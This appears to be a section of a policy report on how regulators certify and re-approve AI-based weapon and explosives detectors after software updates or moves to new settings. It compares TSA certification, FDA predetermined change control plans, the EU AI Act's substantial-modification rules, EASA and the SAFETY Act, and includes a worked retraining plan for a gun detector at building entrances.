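The TSA certifies explosives scanners by testing them against a detection standard. Defense Daily's *TSA Certifies Smiths Detection's IONSCAN 600 ETD* describes certification as the first of three phases toward the agency's list of qualified products. For air cargo, the agency grades devices as "approved" or "qualified". Approved devices have completed its formal tests and can later move up to qualified. Security Journal Americas' *Explosives detection system achieves "qualified" status from TSA* reports that one baggage scanner did so.

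Approval covers the software version as well as the machine. TSA's *Air Cargo Screening Technology List* (2021) names the devices that cargo companies may buy, but only a restricted edition gives the approved and qualified software versions. An outsider can look up a scanner's model and still not know whether its latest software is approved. US rules also keep the performance specifications and test procedures for such equipment from the public, and the EU does not publish its detailed detection requirements.

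Changes to an approved machine also go through testing. In early 2024 the TSA sought engineers to support tests of "Engineering Change Proposals" and other configuration changes to explosives detection systems, according to Passenger Terminal Today. This doesn't show how much of the original certification has to be redone for each change.

New software can also get its own certificate. Pack (2026), in *Smiths Detection CT software achieves TSA Level 2AB certification*, reports that the TSA certified Smiths Detection's software for finding prohibited items at checkpoints. The company presents the certificate as building on the scanners it has already installed at US airports. The equivalent for a weapon detector would be a certificate for new weights running on the old cameras. The TSA certificate confirms that the software meets an explosives standard, so it is weak evidence of how well the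 software finds guns.

One model of scanner has gone through a second certification because the list of threats grew. The HI-SCAN 10080 XCT, a baggage scanner, passed the TSA's laboratory tests for conventional explosives in 2013 and for homemade ones in 2017 (ASDNews, 2017). The manufacturer may have spent most of those four years on development, so the gap does not measure how long certification takes. Even so, four years is far from the goal that Crawford and colleagues set for adaptive baggage screening, which was to install a new detector on the day someone identifies a new threat.

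An older detector may need a new approval even if its owner has changed nothing, because the standard itself can change. *Leidos' explosives trace detector achieves latest security standard* (Bielby, 2025) describes a device certified to a new European standard, G1, ahead of a mandate for all explosives trace detectors in use across the EU.

To judge whether an old certificate is still good enough, officials need to know the reasons for the standard's requirements. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2019) found that the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security had not documented all their key decisions about testing explosive materials and developing detection standards between fiscal years 2014 and 2018. GAO recommended that they document these decisions, and has since recorded the recommendation as implemented.

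### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets manufacturers of AI software have some changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* dates the first final guidance on these plans to December 4, 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

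Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

- A description of the planned changes.
- A method for developing, validating and installing them.
- An assessment of their effects.

Under a plan, the FDA reviews the test before the retrained model exists. A manufacturer that wrote the test after seeing the model could choose one that the model passes.

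Some changes still need a new application, and Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which. The most important limit for a detector moved to a new setting is its intended use. A plan can cover better performance at the authorised task, but not a change to a different task.

### A plan for an entrance detector

Weapon detectors are not medical devices, but an owner and an authority could borrow the format. Suppose an authority has approved a camera system for finding handguns carried through a building's indoor entrances, at distances of two to six metres. The plan might look like this:

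| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain every three months on new footage from the same entrances. Set the alarm threshold anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. |
| Test protocol | Use actors, weapons and days that the model did not train on. Miss no more than two of 124 staged handguns, and raise no alarm on 3,000 harmless people. Otherwise keep the old version. |
| Impact assessment | Retraining may make the model miss guns that the old version found. Run both versions on the same recordings and reject the new one if it misses any gun on an agreed list. |

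Passing the two main tests would support a detection rate of at least 95% and a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, each with 95% confidence. Even a good update, with a true detection rate of 99% and a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, would fail at least one of the tests about 35% of the time.

They also let some bad updates through, and the risk grows with each attempt. Quarterly retraining produces 12 versions in three years. If all 12 had a true detection rate just under 95%, the chance of at least one passing the handgun test would be about 46%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make each test stricter in the way Feng and colleagues propose.

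The owner could then sort possible changes:

| Change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on winter coats and new bags at the entrances | Yes, if the new version passes |
| Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 | Yes, if the system passes at 0.65 |
| Cameras with half the resolution | No, because the plan describes no new cameras |
| Adding metal rods to the banned items | No, because the approval is for handguns |
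| Using the detector in an open square | No, because this is a new intended use |

The last row applies even if the owner doesn't change any weights. The protocol would not help either, because all 124 handguns pass within six metres of a camera at an entrance, while people in the square may be 40 metres away. A version could therefore pass every test in the plan and still miss most guns in the square.

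The owner might try to avoid the problem by asking at the outset for approval to use the detector in "any public place". The authority would then need evidence from open areas before granting the first approval, and the protocol would need to include staged trials at the distances, in the weather and among the crowds found there. Without that evidence, a broad approval would still cover places where the detector had not been tested.

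### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it. The Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

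Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn during use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan and would make a self-updating detector legally possible. But the provider would have to define limits for the updates, which could be hard, given the collapses that Lim and colleagues recorded in classifiers.

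The exception does not mention a model that engineers retrain offline and then freeze. For such a model, the provider has to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests that a sufficiently broad initial assessment might cover retraining on new data, and points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make that assessment.

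Schnurr's examples concern software that ranks job applicants, but several have close parallels in threat detection. Routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind may shift performance between demographic groups. Lowering the cut-off for a shortlist, like lowering an alarm threshold, can change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Extending the software from entry-level jobs to all jobs keeps it within the same listed use but affects more people. Schnurr considers the present rules unclear on all three.

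If the detector were high-risk, it would probably also be unclear whether moving it from an entrance to a square required a new assessment. A system's intended purpose includes its context and conditions of use, so a provider whose instructions named indoor entrances would have trouble arguing that the purpose was unchanged. The provider would have a better argument if the instructions said "public buildings and their surroundings", but could still face a new assessment if the move affected accuracy.

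Schnurr explains that the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, does not require a new assessment to repeat tests or documents for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. If an owner replaced only the alarm's network connection, the old detection tests could still count. It is harder to identify the unaffected aspects of a retrained neural network, because changing a few weights can alter its response to any image.

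*Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described these guidelines as forthcoming and proposed that they list changes that count as substantial and changes that do not. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 instead cover which systems are high-risk.

### Whether a gun-detecting camera is high-risk

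A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III of the Act, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics and law enforcement.

Annex III probably does not cover a camera that only looks for guns. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list object detection, with weapons as the first example, as a police use outside both the law-enforcement and biometrics entries. The guidelines also generally exclude systems that detect a posture suggesting that someone is holding a weapon, provided the system does not identify the person. Automated gunshot detection is also outside the law-enforcement entry. The entry on prohibited student behaviour concerns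 behaviour during tests, so it would not normally apply to a gun detector in a school.

This conclusion is provisional because the European Commission published the guidelines on May 19, 2026 as a draft for comment, and they describe only what would "generally" be the case. A weapon detector could also become high-risk under the infrastructure entry. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that this entry covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Someone might argue that a gun detector guarding a power station is such a component, but the same detector in a shopping street would not be.

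Adding functions to a detector could also change which rules apply to it. If the owner of a gun detector in a square connected it to software that identifies armed people by their faces, the combined system could fall under the rules for biometrics. Keeping the face recognition in a separate program would not avoid those rules, because the Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Having a guard check every alarm would not exempt the combined system either.

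Whoever turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless that provider clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A buyer who expects to add functions should first check the contract for this restriction.

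The Omnibus left Article 43(4) unchanged but gave providers more time. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product laws. Even then, providers will assess their own systems in every Annex III area except biometrics, so a new assessment won't always involve an outside assessor.

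An owner in the EU who moves a plain gun detector from an entrance to a square would therefore probably not need a new assessment under the AI Act, no matter how much the detection rate fell. Other laws, such as data protection laws, would still apply.

### Learning during operation in aviation

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the first proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. Those terms refer to whether the training examples have labels. A model can be trained either way before approval and then stay fixed, so it is unclear from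 this description whether EASA would let a system keep learning in operation.

EASA wants control over which configuration is in use, which suggests that any such permission would come with tight limits. A system that changes its own weights thousands of times a day could meet that condition only if its operator recorded every version and kept the changes within tested bounds.

### Schools and stadiums in the United States

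The clearest federal scheme for American schools and stadiums is the SAFETY Act, which is voluntary and concerns legal liability. Under the Act, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can protect makers of security technology against claims arising from acts of terrorism. Technologies that earn the Act's higher grade, certification, also go on an approved products list. Approvals expire, and one from March 2022 runs out in February 2027. An expiry date forces a review even if the maker reports no changes, but a detector could be retrained many times in five years.

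A school can use a detector that lacks this protection unless another rule or contract requires it. In the school cases described earlier, the checks came from the acceptance criteria CurvePoint offered and the Federal Trade Commission's action against Evolv. State and local rules may add requirements.

A district's contract can require the vendor to announce every new model version, repeat an agreed set of staged trials at the school's own doors, and restore the previous version if the new one fails. Without such a clause, a vendor that updates its software remotely could replace the version the district tested without the district knowing.

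### Full re-approval or changes agreed in advance

Supporters of agreed changes argue that slow approval keeps detectors with known faults in use. Suppose 20 armed people a year pass a detector that finds 80% of weapons, and its maker has a fix that would raise the rate to 95%. The detector misses four weapons a year without the fix and one with it, so a one-year wait for approval means three more missed weapons. A maker that expects such a wait may also hold back small improvements to submit together, or not make them at all.

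Critics reply that a fix can have side effects that the agreed tests were not designed to find. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the second system may perform worse without being changed itself. This can happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification. Security sites have similar chains, for example when a retrained detector sends its scores to an alarm rule that was set for the old model.

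Which risk is greater depends on how often updates do harm and how long the harm goes unnoticed. In the same example, suppose a bad update lowers the detection rate from 80% to 65%, which adds three missed weapons a year, and full re-approval would catch every bad update. If one update in ten is bad, the harm would have to go unnoticed for nine years to cancel the benefit of avoiding a one-year wait. If half of all updates are bad, it would have to go unnoticed for only one year.

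The share of bad updates is hard to estimate for weapon detectors. Bui and colleagues measured side effects of fine-tuning, but did not measure missed weapons. A bad update is also likely to go unnoticed for a long time, because missed guns, unlike missed sepsis cases in a hospital, usually leave no record. The FDA's approach may therefore be riskier for security cameras than for medical software, unless the plan also requires regular staged trials after each update.

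Full re-approval might also miss these side effects. If the authority repeats the same 124 handgun trials, it will overlook the same losses as the maker did. But a full review can reconsider whether the trials still match the detector's use, which is most useful when the detector moves. For routine retraining at the same entrance, the old trials probably still fit, so an agreed plan with a limited number of attempts seems reasonable.

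A detector's design can also reduce the amount of retesting. In the two-stage baggage system from Purdue, a new threat definition changes only the second stage. If the scanner and the kinds of bags stay the same, an authority could accept earlier tests of the first stage and retest only the second stage and the complete system. Moving a similar camera system to a public square would require new tests of both stages.
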